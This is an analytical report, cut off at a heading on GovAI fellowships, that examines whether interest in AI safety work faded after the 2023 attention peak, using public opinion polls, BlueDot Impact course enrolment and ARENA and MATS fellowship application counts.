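# Growth of the AI safety talent pipeline after 2023 and what it shows about habituation

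## The 2023 peak in attention and what fading interest would look like

AI safety is research, policy work and related activity meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People commonly enter the field by taking an introductory course and applying for a fellowship. If accepted, they spend a few months on supervised research, and then they look for a job. These steps make up the field's talent pipeline, which was small until ChatGPT and GPT-4, two AI systems from OpenAI, brought the risks of AI to wide public attention, mainly in 2023.

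New and more capable systems have kept coming since then, and people may have got used to them, losing both the shock of 2023 and the wish to do anything about the risks. Opinion polls can test this idea on the general public. For would-be safety workers, the evidence is how many people enrol, apply, win places and find jobs each year. These counts have an advantage over polls because an application can take hours or days, while answering a poll takes almost no time. But the counts also depend on people other than newcomers, so they can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with interest.

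### Habituation and the issue-attention cycle

In psychology, habituation means a weakening response to a repeated stimulus. The encyclopedia article *Habituation and Sensitization in Vertebrates* gives the example of a cat hearing a bell. The cat turns its head toward the sound at the first ring, but after many rings it turns less far and less often. The bell still sets off the same electrical activity at the first relay of the hearing pathway, and a different stimulus can still make the cat turn its head, so the cat hasn't gone deaf or grown tired. If a mouse then runs past, the cat may respond to the bell again. Psychologists call this return of the response dishabituation.

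Richard Thompson and Alden Spencer set out the standard list of habituation's characteristics in 1966, and Catharine Rankin and colleagues revised it in 2009. *Habituation mechanisms and their importance for cognitive function* (Schmid, Wilson and Rankin, 2015) reports that the revision changed very little. Several items on the 1966 list, which Florida State University's *Characteristics of Habituation* summarizes, are relevant to AI. The response usually falls along a negative exponential curve, so the biggest drops come with the first few repetitions. It falls faster when the stimuli are frequent or weak, and it tends to recover if the stimulus stops for a while.

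Habituation gives a mixed prediction for AI releases. Releases come at short intervals, which should speed habituation, but they also bring stronger systems, and people should get used to strong stimuli more slowly. A system that can do something startlingly new may act more like a new stimulus than a repeated one. The shape of the habituation curve gives a somewhat firmer prediction. If people began to habituate with the releases of late 2022 and early 2023, much of the drop in their response should have come by 2024 or so.

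Something like tiredness can also reduce the number of applicants. Someone who stops applying after four rejections, or because their savings have run out, may care about AI risk as much as ever. Repetition can also strengthen a response, which psychologists call sensitization. In the dual-process theory that Schmid and colleagues describe, habituation and sensitization are independent processes that together determine behavior. A rising count of applicants would therefore not prove that nobody had habituated.

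All of this comes from experiments on simple reactions in single animals. Political science has an account that fits a whole public better. In 1972 the American economist Anthony Downs described the "issue-attention cycle" in an essay that the blog post *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. For some time, only experts and interest groups worry about a bad social condition. Then dramatic events alarm the public, which briefly believes in a quick solution. Gradually people see what they would have to give up for a solution, and who benefits from leaving things as they are. Interest declines and another issue takes over. After that, the problem still gets more attention than it did before the alarm, and interest in it occasionally revives.

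Downs attributes declining interest partly to boredom, but also to people getting discouraged or finding the subject threatening and putting it out of their minds. Interest in AI safety could therefore decline as Downs describes without much habituation. AI also may not go through the cycle at all. Downs thought the problems that do go through it hurt a minority of people, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and have no intrinsic excitement or have lost it. AI benefits powerful companies and a great many users, but it is harder to say that it has stopped being exciting.

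Downs also observed that organizations founded during the alarm usually outlive it. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for this pattern in 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as the founding, replacement or abolition of an agency. In almost every policy area the changes clustered in a particular decade, and these clusters came during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then declined, but where the data covered both sides of a peak, it averaged 66% more afterwards than before. The comparison is rough because it goes decade by decade, and for a peak in the 1940s the "before" is only 1933 to 1939. Still, the higher activity after the peak is relevant here because AI safety courses and fellowships are themselves organizations, and they can go on recruiting after the public has moved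 on.

### The attention peak and what came after

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. *Mapping ChatGPT in Mainstream Media to Unravel Jobs and Diversity Challenges* (2023) counted headlines about ChatGPT and AI and found that they multiplied over those months. In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement, signed by senior figures in the field, that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November, the British government hosted an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

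YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported that the share of people in Britain who saw AI as a top threat to human survival had risen by ten percentage points. The tone of the news also changed, though perhaps by less than people remember. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) sorted the wording of news articles into "frames", the typical situations that words call up, and found that danger-related frames rose from 1.76% of the total before ChatGPT to 2.19% after it. Even so, Techdirt's *2023* complained that the idea of existential risk had captured the AI industry, its press coverage and its regulation.

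By the following spring, some journalists thought the surge of attention was over. Axios' *Doomers have lost the AI fight* (May 2024) argued that catastrophe seemed more and more far-fetched as the public got used to the limits and frustrations of real AI tools, which is close to a claim of habituation. OODA Loop's look back at the year, *Silicon Valley stifled the AI doom movement in 2024*, argued instead that the tech industry's practical and prosperous vision of AI had drowned out the warnings, which is closer to Downs's idea of issues that compete for attention.

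The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", which provides a check on these claims. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), 36% in December 2024 and 37% the following March. By June 2025 it was back to 43% (YouGov, 2025). Some of the later samples were much smaller, and the June 2025 poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, but sampling error would not easily explain a ten-point fall. So concern did drop after the peak, and most of the loss was recovered within half a year of the December 2024 low.

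The recovery has since gone further among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, put their share at 61%, up from 42% in 2023. The share among conservatives hardly moved, from 45% to 44%. If boredom with AI were the cause, it should have affected both groups. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% of respondents concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. The wording differs from YouGov's, so the figure doesn't extend the series, but it is hard to reconcile with a loss of public interest in the danger.

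Pew Research Center asks the milder question of whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of US adults who are more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 42% in 2023 to 39% in 2024, then rose to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026. The trend among younger adults may be more relevant to the pipeline, since students and recent graduates are an obvious audience for introductory courses and fellowships.

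The 2024 dip in concern probably didn't happen simply because people were hearing less about AI. The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about it rose from 26% in 2022 to 47% in 2025, with seven points of that rise in the final year, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*.

None of these polls measures attention very directly, and people can worry about AI without acting on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Taking a course or applying for a fellowship requires much more than agreeing with a pollster, and the number of people who do either could in principle rise while general concern falls, or the reverse.

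Organizations' attention to AI risk kept growing while the public's dipped. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found mentions of AI risk in 9.8% of company annual reports in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. Including AI in a list of business risks is not a strong sign of alarm, and annual reports lag behind events. Most of those from 2023 covered financial years that had ended in 2022. Because of this lag, an institutional response can grow fastest when public attention is lowest. Warnings of existential risk also revived in 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper hostile to these warnings, describes a "dramatic resurgence" of them and names the scenario *AI 2027* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

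If would-be safety workers follow the public mood, the talent pipeline should also dip in 2024 or early 2025, perhaps with some delay.

### Who decides at each stage, and what the counts should do

People move through the pipeline by taking a course, applying for a fellowship, getting a place, training and finding a job. Newcomers themselves decide whether to take a course or apply for a fellowship. Enrolment in a free course with room for large numbers should follow their interest fairly closely, though publicity matters too. For fellowships, a program may publish the number of people who began an application or the smaller number who completed every required step. Completed applications are the better evidence of commitment.

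Selectors, usually program staff and mentors, choose who gets a place, and funders largely determine how many places there are. A fellowship with thirty places admits thirty people whether three hundred or three thousand apply. Fellows then decide whether to finish the training and whether to stay in the field afterwards. Employers make hiring decisions within their budgets, so hiring can stall while interest is high or grow quickly while interest is flat.

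After 2023, interest could have faded, levelled off or kept growing. The table sets out what each case predicts, if nothing else changes.

| Stage | Fading | Plateau | Continued growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course | Fewer new learners each year | About the same number each year | More new learners each year |
| Application | Fewer completed applications per round | About the same number per round | More completed applications per round |
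| Place | Numbers hold while funders pay; a larger share of applicants gets in | Numbers follow budgets, and so does the share who get in | A smaller share gets in unless places grow as fast as applications |
| Training | More fellows drop out or leave for other work | Little change | Little change, or fewer departures |
| Job: hires per year | A late fall, once employers run short of candidates | Steady, if budgets are steady | More hires, if employers can pay for them |
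| Job: people employed | Still rises until leavers outnumber joiners | Rises by about the same number each year | Rises by more each year |

Enrolments and applications are the best measures of whether interest is fading. The numbers of places and jobs are poor measures because funding can hide a rise or fall in interest, and because they respond late. A student who read about GPT-4 in the spring of 2023 might take a course that autumn, apply for fellowships during 2024 and start work in 2025. Strong hiring in 2025 could therefore reflect interest from two years earlier, and a loss of interest would appear in the hiring figures last.

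Slower growth is also different from fading interest. If applications to a program go from 1,000 to 2,000 and then to 2,400, growth has dropped from 100% to 20%, but more people applied than ever before. Interest would have faded in the table's sense only if the last number were below 2,000.

The last two rows of the table differ because one is a flow and the other a stock. A flow is the number of people who enter during a period, such as the applicants or hires of one year. A stock is the number present at a given date, such as everyone employed in AI safety on January 1. This year's stock equals last year's stock, plus the people who joined, minus the people who left. It keeps rising for as long as joiners outnumber leavers, even if there are fewer joiners every year. Take an invented field that starts with 500 workers:

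- Year 1: 200 join and 50 leave, so the field has 650 workers.
- Year 2: 150 join and 50 leave, so it has 750.
- Year 3: 100 join and 50 leave, so it has 800.

Recruitment halved between the first year and the third, but the field is still 60% bigger than when it started. A chart of headcount would show this decline only as a slight bend in a rising line, and the line would not turn down until fewer than 50 people joined in a year. Running totals, such as the number of people who have ever finished a course, can mislead even more because they cannot fall. Finding out whether interest faded requires looking at how many new people came in each year. Even if that number rises, there could be some habituation, because each person's response could weaken while more people hear about AI safety.

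## Enrolment in introductory AI safety courses

Many people's first step into the field is a free online course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. Most of them now start with a course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, the course takes 25 hours, either in five days or over five weeks. Each day or week, participants read and write for three hours, then join about eight others on Zoom for a two-hour, facilitator-led discussion.

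Joining is free, and people with full-time jobs can take the slower version, but everyone has to apply. BlueDot Impact's *Is the AGI strategy course right for you?* says that more than half of applications fail and that good ones come from people who are already doing something about AI risk, such as applying for jobs, going to events or writing. Anyone can read the course material online for free, so applicants presumably also want the discussions, the certificate or the contacts. Enrolling therefore takes some commitment, though much less than moving to another city for a fellowship.

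Jones (2024), in *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, found that about 51% of applications to one BlueDot course followed a recommendation, as did 60% of the applications that BlueDot accepted. (Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.) Common sources were the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Search engines brought in 8%. Search traffic to BlueDot's website had been very stable for a year before staff improved the site in early 2024. Clicks from Google then rose by 174%. That year covers most of 2023, so the attention peak doesn't seem to have led many more people to search for the course.

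### How many people BlueDot has trained

The timeline in BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists a first AI safety course with 400 participants in 2022, "trained 900" in 2023, "trained 3,500" in 2024 and "trained over 10,000 people" in 2026. These figures are not a single series because some are annual and others are running totals.

The 400 people in 2022 took a single course. The 900 must be an annual figure, because BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024–2026*, a fundraising document from June 2024, lists 800 people for 2023. A pilot course on pandemics had 100 participants that year, which may explain the difference between 800 and 900. The 10,000 is a running total since 2022.

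The 3,500 could be the number of people BlueDot trained in 2024 alone or its running total at the end of that year. If it covers 2024 alone, the total had reached at least 4,800 by the end of the year. But BlueDot Impact's *Announcing incubator week v2* put the total at only "over 5,000" in autumn 2025, and BlueDot Impact's job advertisement *Community & Operations Generalist* put it at "over 6,000" around the start of 2026. Enrolment would have dropped by a third or more in 2025, just as BlueDot moved to monthly intakes. If 3,500 is the running total, about 2,200 people joined in 2024 and somewhat more in 2025. An estimate from March 2025 puts the number of participants in 2024 at about 2,500, which fits the running total much better.

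The table shows both readings. The later figures are differences between successive rounded totals, so they could easily be off by several hundred.

| Year | New participants if 3,500 is a running total | New participants if 3,500 is annual |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 400 or more | 400 or more |
| 2023 | 900 | 900 |
| 2024 | about 2,200 | 3,500 |
| 2025 | 2,500–3,500 | 1,200–2,200 |
| 2026, to early December | 5,000–6,000 | 5,000–6,000 |

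In its report on 2023, BlueDot Impact counted over 2,000 graduates of its AI safety courses since 2022, which fits neither column, since 400 and 900 make only 1,300. The timeline may leave out several hundred participants in other 2022 courses. The 2,000 may also be imprecise, since the fundraising document gave the same number some months later for everyone trained to date. If it is right, the number of new participants in 2024 falls to about 1,500 on the running-total reading, which is still well above 2023. The annual reading becomes very hard to believe, because BlueDot would have trained more than 5,500 people before 2025.

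"Trained" most likely means that someone took part, whether or not they finished. In late 2024, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Operations Specialist* advertised a "graduate community of over 2,000", which is a little under 60% of 3,500 and a believable completion rate. According to Jones's *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (2024), 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% handed in a final project, which they needed for a certificate at the time. In the March round, attendance was slightly higher, at 71%, but only 36% finished a project.

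The totals also include people who took biosecurity courses, which deal with pandemics and biological weapons. They made up a small part of the total in 2023, but by November 2026 biosecurity was one of the four courses BlueDot Impact advertised on its home page. The number of people who studied AI safety is therefore lower than the totals in the table, particularly in the last two years. It may be lower still if BlueDot counts people twice when they take a second course.

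Even with these problems, enrolment clearly rose from 2023 to 2024, when public concern about AI was falling. In June 2024 BlueDot expected to train about 5,000 people in 2025, but it fell well short on either reading. If the low point in public concern at the end of 2024 affected the courses, it most likely slowed growth in 2025, before enrolment roughly doubled the next year.

### Applications

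BlueDot does not have room for everyone, so the number of applications should follow interest more closely than the number of participants does. Published figures are patchy. The summer 2021 course drew about 260 applications, when its organizer had expected 50. The next course, in January 2022, drew 450 and made 342 offers, an acceptance rate of 76%. (More than a third of the people accepted were working in AI safety two years later.)

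By March 2025, BlueDot Impact was accepting 28% of applicants to its 12-week alignment course and 47% to its governance course. By that autumn, it had received over 2,000 applications to its new AGI Strategy and Technical AI Safety courses, the first of which had opened a few months earlier.

If BlueDot trained at least 5,000 people in 2026 and turned down more than half of applications, it received more than 10,000 applications that year. This rough estimate assumes that its other courses are about as selective as AGI Strategy. A recruiter's advertisement from the spring, Jack & Jill's *Course Operations Lead at BlueDot Impact*, mentions hundreds of applications a week, which comes to about the same number over a year, though such advertisements tend to exaggerate.

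Applications grew faster than places between 2022 and 2026, even though the number of places grew a great deal. Continued growth in interest would produce this pattern, but 10,000 applications represent fewer than 10,000 people because some people apply more than once. BlueDot has sometimes accepted people on their third or fourth attempt, and frequent rounds let rejected applicants try again within weeks.

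### How enrolment can grow without more interest

Jones explained that until 2024, the number of places usually depended on how many facilitators BlueDot could find. BlueDot then began paying "teaching fellows" to lead several groups each. If 1,000 suitable people apply and there are facilitators for 300, doubling the number of facilitators doubles enrolment without any change in interest.

Shorter courses have a similar effect. In 2024 a group met weekly for eight weeks and then spent four weeks on projects. An AGI Strategy group meets only five times, so the same facilitator can lead more groups in a year. More people can also find time for a five-day course.

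More frequent intakes can also increase applications without any increase in interest. At the start of 2023, BlueDot launched a course every four or five months. In 2024, AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Course*, on the website BlueDot used for its AI safety courses, still listed a round only every four months. Intakes became monthly in 2025, and some five-day courses ran more often than that. Suppose 100 people become interested every month, and each applies only if a deadline falls within the next month. Three rounds a year would draw 300 applications, while monthly rounds would draw 1,200 from the same number of interested people.

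BlueDot could also pay to reach more people. At the start of 2023 it did no marketing and relied on word of mouth. In the June 2024 round, according to Jones, LinkedIn advertisements cost about £76 per application and £228 per accepted applicant. At that rate, £100,000 would bring in roughly 440 more participants, or about half of 2023's enrolment. The cost per participant would probably rise as the easiest people to reach signed up, and people who come through advertisements may be less committed. In the March round, a third of participants from LinkedIn advertisements dropped out, compared with 17% of all participants.

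BlueDot has had much more money since 2024. By the middle of that year it had raised $4 million, according to BlueDot Impact's *Software Engineer*, another job advertisement. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant of $25.6 million over three years, which Good Ventures, a foundation that works with it, lists among its grants. By late 2026 BlueDot had raised $71 million in total, and its team had grown from five in late 2025 to 20. Some of the money goes to participants. BlueDot opened the AGI Strategy course alongside a $1 million fund for new projects, and BlueDot Impact's *Startup studio* reports that the course attracted 15 founders who had each raised at least $1 million before. The chance of funding will attract some people who would not have applied for the reading and discussion alone.

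We can crudely correct for the shorter courses by counting hours of study instead of participants. In 2023 a course took about five hours a week for two or three months, or roughly 50 hours in all. In 2026 a course takes 25 hours. The 900 people who enrolled in 2023 therefore signed up for about 45,000 hours, and the 5,000 to 6,000 who enrolled in 2026 signed up for between 125,000 and 150,000. By this measure enrolment has grown about threefold since 2023, compared with about sixfold by headcount. Threefold growth is still a lot, but extra facilitators, more frequent rounds and advertising could account for a good part of it.

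### Other courses and student groups

Student and local groups also run introductory courses, often with BlueDot's materials. In early 2024, BlueDot Impact estimated that over 100 local groups were doing so. With only ten participants each, these groups would have taught 1,000 people, more than BlueDot taught in 2023. Nobody seems to have counted these groups year by year, so a considerable rise or fall in student interest could have gone unrecorded. AI Safety Collab, a network that supports such groups, reported in 2025 that 63% of participants in its earlier rounds had completed the course. It had reached about 400 people by that spring.

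Bootcamps are full-time, in-person courses, usually for people who already know something about AI safety. ML4Good announced four more free camps in Europe for the autumn of 2026, each for about 20 people. Bootcamp enrolment mostly reflects how many camps the organizers can afford to run.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is more useful for measuring interest because it has published application numbers for three successive, similar rounds. Its earlier reports give the number of participants in those rounds. ARENA is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches machine-learning skills for technical safety research. Applicants who pass the first stage take a coding test and then an interview.

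| Round | Applications closed | Applications | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 5.0 | February 2025 | about 330 | 28 |
| ARENA 6.0 | June 2025 | about 280 | 27 |
| ARENA 7.0 | October 2025 | about 370 | 29 |

Applications fell by 15% between the first and second rounds, then rose by 32% in the third. The drop might be a delayed effect of the low in public concern six months earlier. It might equally have happened because the June deadline came only four months after the previous one, and many people who wanted to apply had just done so. Three rounds in a single year are too few to tell which explanation is right, and they can't be compared with 2023.

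However, ARENA lacks most of the things that could have inflated BlueDot's numbers. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200, but the program stayed at about 30 places. The last two rounds had essentially the same structure, and ARENA advertised both in the same narrow channels, such as the 80,000 Hours job board and its own growing mailing list. Under these steadier conditions, applications rose by 12% between February and October 2025, so interest in this kind of training was probably holding up or growing slowly. BlueDot's enrolment was also growing more slowly at the time than it had the year before.

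## Applications to the MATS research fellowship

MATS is a much bigger commitment than ARENA or a BlueDot course. Fellows spend 10 to 12 weeks on a full-time research project under an experienced mentor, usually in Berkeley or London, and about three quarters of them stay for an extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS also covers housing and travel and pays a stipend, so people have reasons to apply besides worry about AI. Its application figures are useful because they start before the attention peak and run into 2026, and because applying has usually taken real work.

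### How people apply

For most of the program's history, mentors chose their own fellows. In the summer 2025 round, applicants filled out a general form and then applied to one or more "streams," whose mentors reviewed the applications independently (MATS, 2025). A stream is one mentor, or a few who share a research agenda.

Mentors' questions could be hard. In the winter of 2023–24, Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open research problem and then show the result. Another mentor asked applicants to give their favorite definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a type of mathematical model, and explain their choice. MATS knew that hard questions would discourage some promising people, but mentors had little time, and the organizers preferred rejecting a strong applicant to admitting a weak one. Mentors in that round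 accepted between 2.6% and 33% of their applicants. According to MATS, one mentor in the previous round found nobody good enough.

MATS (2024) warned applicants that the application was "longer than it first seems", because the mentors' questions did not appear until the applicant picked a mentor.

MATS centralized part of the review for its winter 2026 program, which it calls cohort 9. Even then, MATS told people that it would consider them only if they completed at least one stream's application. The bigger change came with cohort 10, in summer 2026. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* describes three stages:

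1. Applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more broad research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. A language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria.
3. The people with the best grades chose particular streams. The mentors ranked them, and those at the top got offers.

Three quarters of applicants chose the empirical track, where research skills made up 50% of the overall grade, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience far from a stream's topic counted for 60% of its normal value. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed the first screen and 804 reached the third stage. Mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers.

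MATS was also relying less on CodeSignal, a coding test it had introduced in the winter of 2023–24. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that applicants with high scores had been more likely to get in, but that the test did not predict how mentors later rated the fellows.

Nanda's stream ran outside the central process, with an earlier deadline and a five-week online trial for about 32 people, according to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025). For everyone else, the first form had become much shorter. MATS (2026) told applicants that most people finished it in one or two hours, a fraction of the time Nanda's question alone had required two years earlier.

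### Completed applications by cohort

The counts for cohorts 6 to 10 come from MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* and cover completed applications. The counts for cohorts 4 and 5 come from MATS's retrospectives, which give the number of applicants. The last column compares each round with the same season a year earlier.

| Cohort | Program | Application window | Applications | Change on same season |
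|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Summer 2023 | closed 7 May 2023 | 461 | – |
| 5 | Winter 2023–24 | 20 October to 17 November 2023 | 429 | – |
| 6 | Summer 2024 | rolling, closed 7 April 2024 | 1,184 | +157% |
| 7 | Winter 2024–25 | 11 September to 6 October 2024 | 878 | +105% |
| 8 | Summer 2025 | 19 March to 18 April 2025 | 1,454 | +23% |
| 9 | Winter 2026 | late August to 2 October 2025 | 1,296 | +48% |
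| 10 | Summer 2026 | 16 December 2025 to 18 January 2026 | 2,210 | +52% |

MATS (2026), an analysis of applications to cohorts 6 to 10, found at most 24 duplicates in any one cohort, too few to be a problem here.

Applications fell by 26% between cohorts 6 and 7, rose by 66% between cohorts 7 and 8, then fell by 11% and rose by 71%. Comparing only two adjacent rows of the table could therefore suggest that interest was either collapsing or booming, depending on the rows chosen.

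The pattern is mostly seasonal. All three winter programs drew fewer applications than the summer program before them, and every summer program drew more than the winter program before it. Students made up about a third of fellows in summer 2023 and almost half the following winter, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the pattern came from students being free in the summer, unless the extra students who apply in summer rarely get in. Comparing summers with summers and winters with winters removes most of the seasonal effect, whatever its cause.

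Adding up the two rounds that closed in each calendar year is another way to do this. MATS received 890 applications in 2023, 2,062 in 2024 and 2,750 in 2025. Applications therefore rose by 132% in the first year and by 33% in the second. These totals count a person twice if they applied to both rounds, and some people do come back: about a quarter of cohort 10's applicants had applied to an earlier cohort, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*

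### The dip in autumn 2024

Applications for Cohort 7 closed in October 2024, about two months before YouGov recorded its lowest level of public concern about AI causing human extinction. If interest in safety work faded after the peak in attention, the decline should have appeared around then.

However, 878 applications is about twice the 429 that MATS received for the previous winter program. By that comparison, interest had grown a lot in a year, and the drop from the summer was mostly the usual winter dip.

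Applications fell from the summer program to the winter program each year, but they fell most in 2024. The winter program drew 93% as many applications as the preceding summer program in 2023, 74% as many in 2024 and 89% as many in 2025. If the 2024 dip had been about as deep as the other two, cohort 7 would have had roughly 1,080 applications, or 200 more than it did. Some of those 200 people may have lost interest, but the application windows also differed. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, people could apply for summer 2024 on a rolling basis, and MATS extended the final deadline by two weeks. The main window for the winter program lasted only 25 days. A long window followed by a short one would deepen the dip even if interest stayed the same.

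The next round, for summer 2025, is a better sign of weakness. Applications closed that April, a few months after the low in public concern, and were up by only 23% on the previous summer. Growth recovered to 48% in the round that closed in October 2025, by which time public concern had recovered too. BlueDot's enrolment also seems to have grown slowly in 2025. Would-be safety workers may therefore follow the public mood a little, with a short delay. However, the long window for summer 2024 could again explain part of the slowdown, because it raised the total against which summer 2025 is compared. Both rounds in 2025 still drew more applications than the same rounds in 2024, so the low in concern can at most have slowed the growth.

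### Two acceptance rates for the same summer

There are two published acceptance rates for summer 2025, 4.3% and about 7%. MATS's *Summer 2025* puts the number of fellows at 98, which is enough to work out where both rates come from:

- 98 is 4.3% of about 2,280, the number of people who entered the first stage.
- 98 is 6.7% of 1,454, the number who completed an application.

Both rates are correct, but they measure different things. About 830 people, or 36% of those who started, never finished. Many probably gave up when they saw the mentors' questions.

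The higher rate is the one to compare with earlier years. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows, which implies about 94 applicants. MATS accepted 15% in each of the two rounds that closed in 2023, and for winter 2024–25 it expected to take 80 people, or about 9% of applicants. Getting in became a little over twice as hard between 2023 and 2025, because applications grew faster than places. Comparing the 15% rate in 2023 with the 4.3% rate in 2025 would overstate the change, making it seem three and a half times as hard.

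The same distinction causes a much bigger problem for cohort 10. Its 2,210 completed applications, minus seven duplicates, match the 2,203 people who entered the first stage, who had filled out the short general form but not yet chosen a stream. In summer 2025, only people who had also applied to a stream counted as having completed an application. The 2,210 may therefore be more comparable to that summer's 2,280 first-stage applicants than to its 1,454 completed applications. If so, applications fell by 3% between the two summers rather than rising by 52%.

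If cohort 10's applicants had needed to answer mentors' questions straight away, and 36% had given up as a result, about 1,400 would have finished, slightly fewer than the year before.

That calculation probably makes cohort 10 look worse than it was. Its first form may have required more than the general form in 2025 did, since it gave a language model enough material to grade. The deadline came only nine months after the previous summer's and three and a half months after the winter program's, and the application period included Christmas. But a form that takes an hour or two should attract people who would never have attempted the old one. Based on the published figures, the true change in interest could be anywhere from a small fall to a rise of about half.

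For this reason, the winter figures are better evidence than the record set in summer 2026. Applicants for winter 2024–25 and winter 2026 all had to apply to particular streams, and both rounds closed in early October. Completed applications rose by 48% between the two rounds. The winter 2026 window was about ten days longer. The extra time may have helped, but it is unlikely to explain more than 400 extra applications.

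Application numbers will get harder to compare because MATS added an autumn program in 2026, giving that year three main deadlines (January, June and September) instead of two. MATS expected the autumn round to draw at least as many applicants as cohort 10.

### How fast applications have grown

Ryan Kidd, one of MATS's two executive directors, wrote in 2025 that applications from prospective fellows were growing 1.8-fold a year. The table seems to show much slower growth. Applications rose from 1,184 for cohort 6 to 2,210 for cohort 10 two years later, which is 1.37-fold a year.

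Kidd did not say which period the figure covered, but starting a year earlier explains most of the gap. Applications for the summer program rose from 461 in 2023 to 1,454 in 2025, a 3.15-fold increase over two years, or 1.78-fold a year. Applications for the winter programs rose from 429 to 1,296 in two years, or 1.74-fold a year. A calculation that starts with cohort 6 leaves out the jump from 461 to 1,184, by far the largest in the table.

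Each growth rate is right for its own period but is a poor predictor of growth in the other. Applying the 1.8 growth rate to the number of applications in summer 2025 gives about 2,600 for summer 2026. MATS received 2,210, even though the application form had become easier.

Summer 2023 applications closed in May, less than two months after GPT-4 came out, and the number of applications had already grown about fivefold in a year. Six months later it was slightly lower. Then, between November 2023 and April 2024, it nearly tripled. If the attention peak caused this jump, it did so with a delay of about a year.

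A delay like that is plausible because people could not easily apply right after reading about GPT-4. MATS (2023) expected the people it accepted to complete BlueDot's alignment course or something similar before the program started.

But MATS also changed the summer 2024 round in ways that would have brought in more people. It took applications on a rolling basis, extended the deadline, and planned to include at least two mentors in technical governance, which it had largely left out before. It also split the application into stages, and if the 1,184 includes people who completed only the first stage, some of the jump comes from a change in counting. The effect of advertising is harder to assess. MATS (2023) had tried a Twitter post and a mention on a popular AI safety YouTube channel for the summer 2023 round, but had not yet seen a "massive influx" from either.

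Growth has clearly slowed since then. Percentages tend to shrink as the starting number gets bigger, so the number of added applications is also useful. The summer program gained about 720 applications between 2023 and 2024 but only 270 between 2024 and 2025. The winter program gained 449 and then 418, which is hardly any slowdown. A plateau fits the summer figures fairly well but not the winter ones.

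### Applicants' education

More applications could simply mean more applications from people with little chance of getting in. MATS has published the education levels of its applicants, which ought to help with this, but the figures need some care:

| Cohort | Doctoral | Master's | Bachelor's | No college | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20% | 32% | 44% | 2% | 98% |
| 7 | 24% | 34% | 38% | 2% | 98% |
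| 8 | 27% | 33% | 36% | 2% | 98% |
| 9 | 28% | 36% | 35% | 2% | 101% |
| 10 | 8% | 32% | 35% | 0% | 75% |

Between cohorts 6 and 9, the share of applicants at bachelor's level fell from 44% to 35%, and the share at doctoral level rose from 20% to 28%. Yet in a written summary next to these figures, MATS concluded that applicants were slowly becoming less credentialed, with a growing share at bachelor's level and a modestly shrinking share at doctoral level.

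The only sign of a decline in doctorates is the 8% for cohort 10, and that row adds up to just 75%. Rounding or a few blank answers could explain the small gaps in the other rows, but a quarter of all applicants is too many for rounding. MATS left applicants with no recorded education level out of the breakdown, so the missing quarter may have skipped the question or given answers that did not match the four categories. Depending on how many of them belonged in the doctoral category, the doctoral share could have fallen to 8% or risen to as much as 33%, so the cohort 10 row can't be used to judge the trend.

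If we convert the percentages in the earlier rows into numbers of people, nearly all the growth between summer 2024 and summer 2025 came from applicants at master's or doctoral level. The number at master's level rose from about 380 to 480 and the number at doctoral level from about 240 to 390, while the number at bachelor's level stayed almost exactly the same, at about 520. Between the winter programs of 2024–25 and 2026, every group grew substantially except the very small one without college, and the doctoral group again grew fastest, by about 70%.

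Applicants with doctorates have usually put years into another subject and have other jobs open to them, so they do not seem to be applying on a whim. But a doctorate does not prove concern about AI risk, and these applicants may be looking for a way to leave academia. Cohort 10's first screen is also somewhat reassuring about the larger pool of 2026, since the language model rejected fewer than one applicant in ten. However, that rate depends on the minimum standard MATS set, which was low enough for the next stage to remove 60% of the people who had passed.

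## Applications to GovAI and other fellowships

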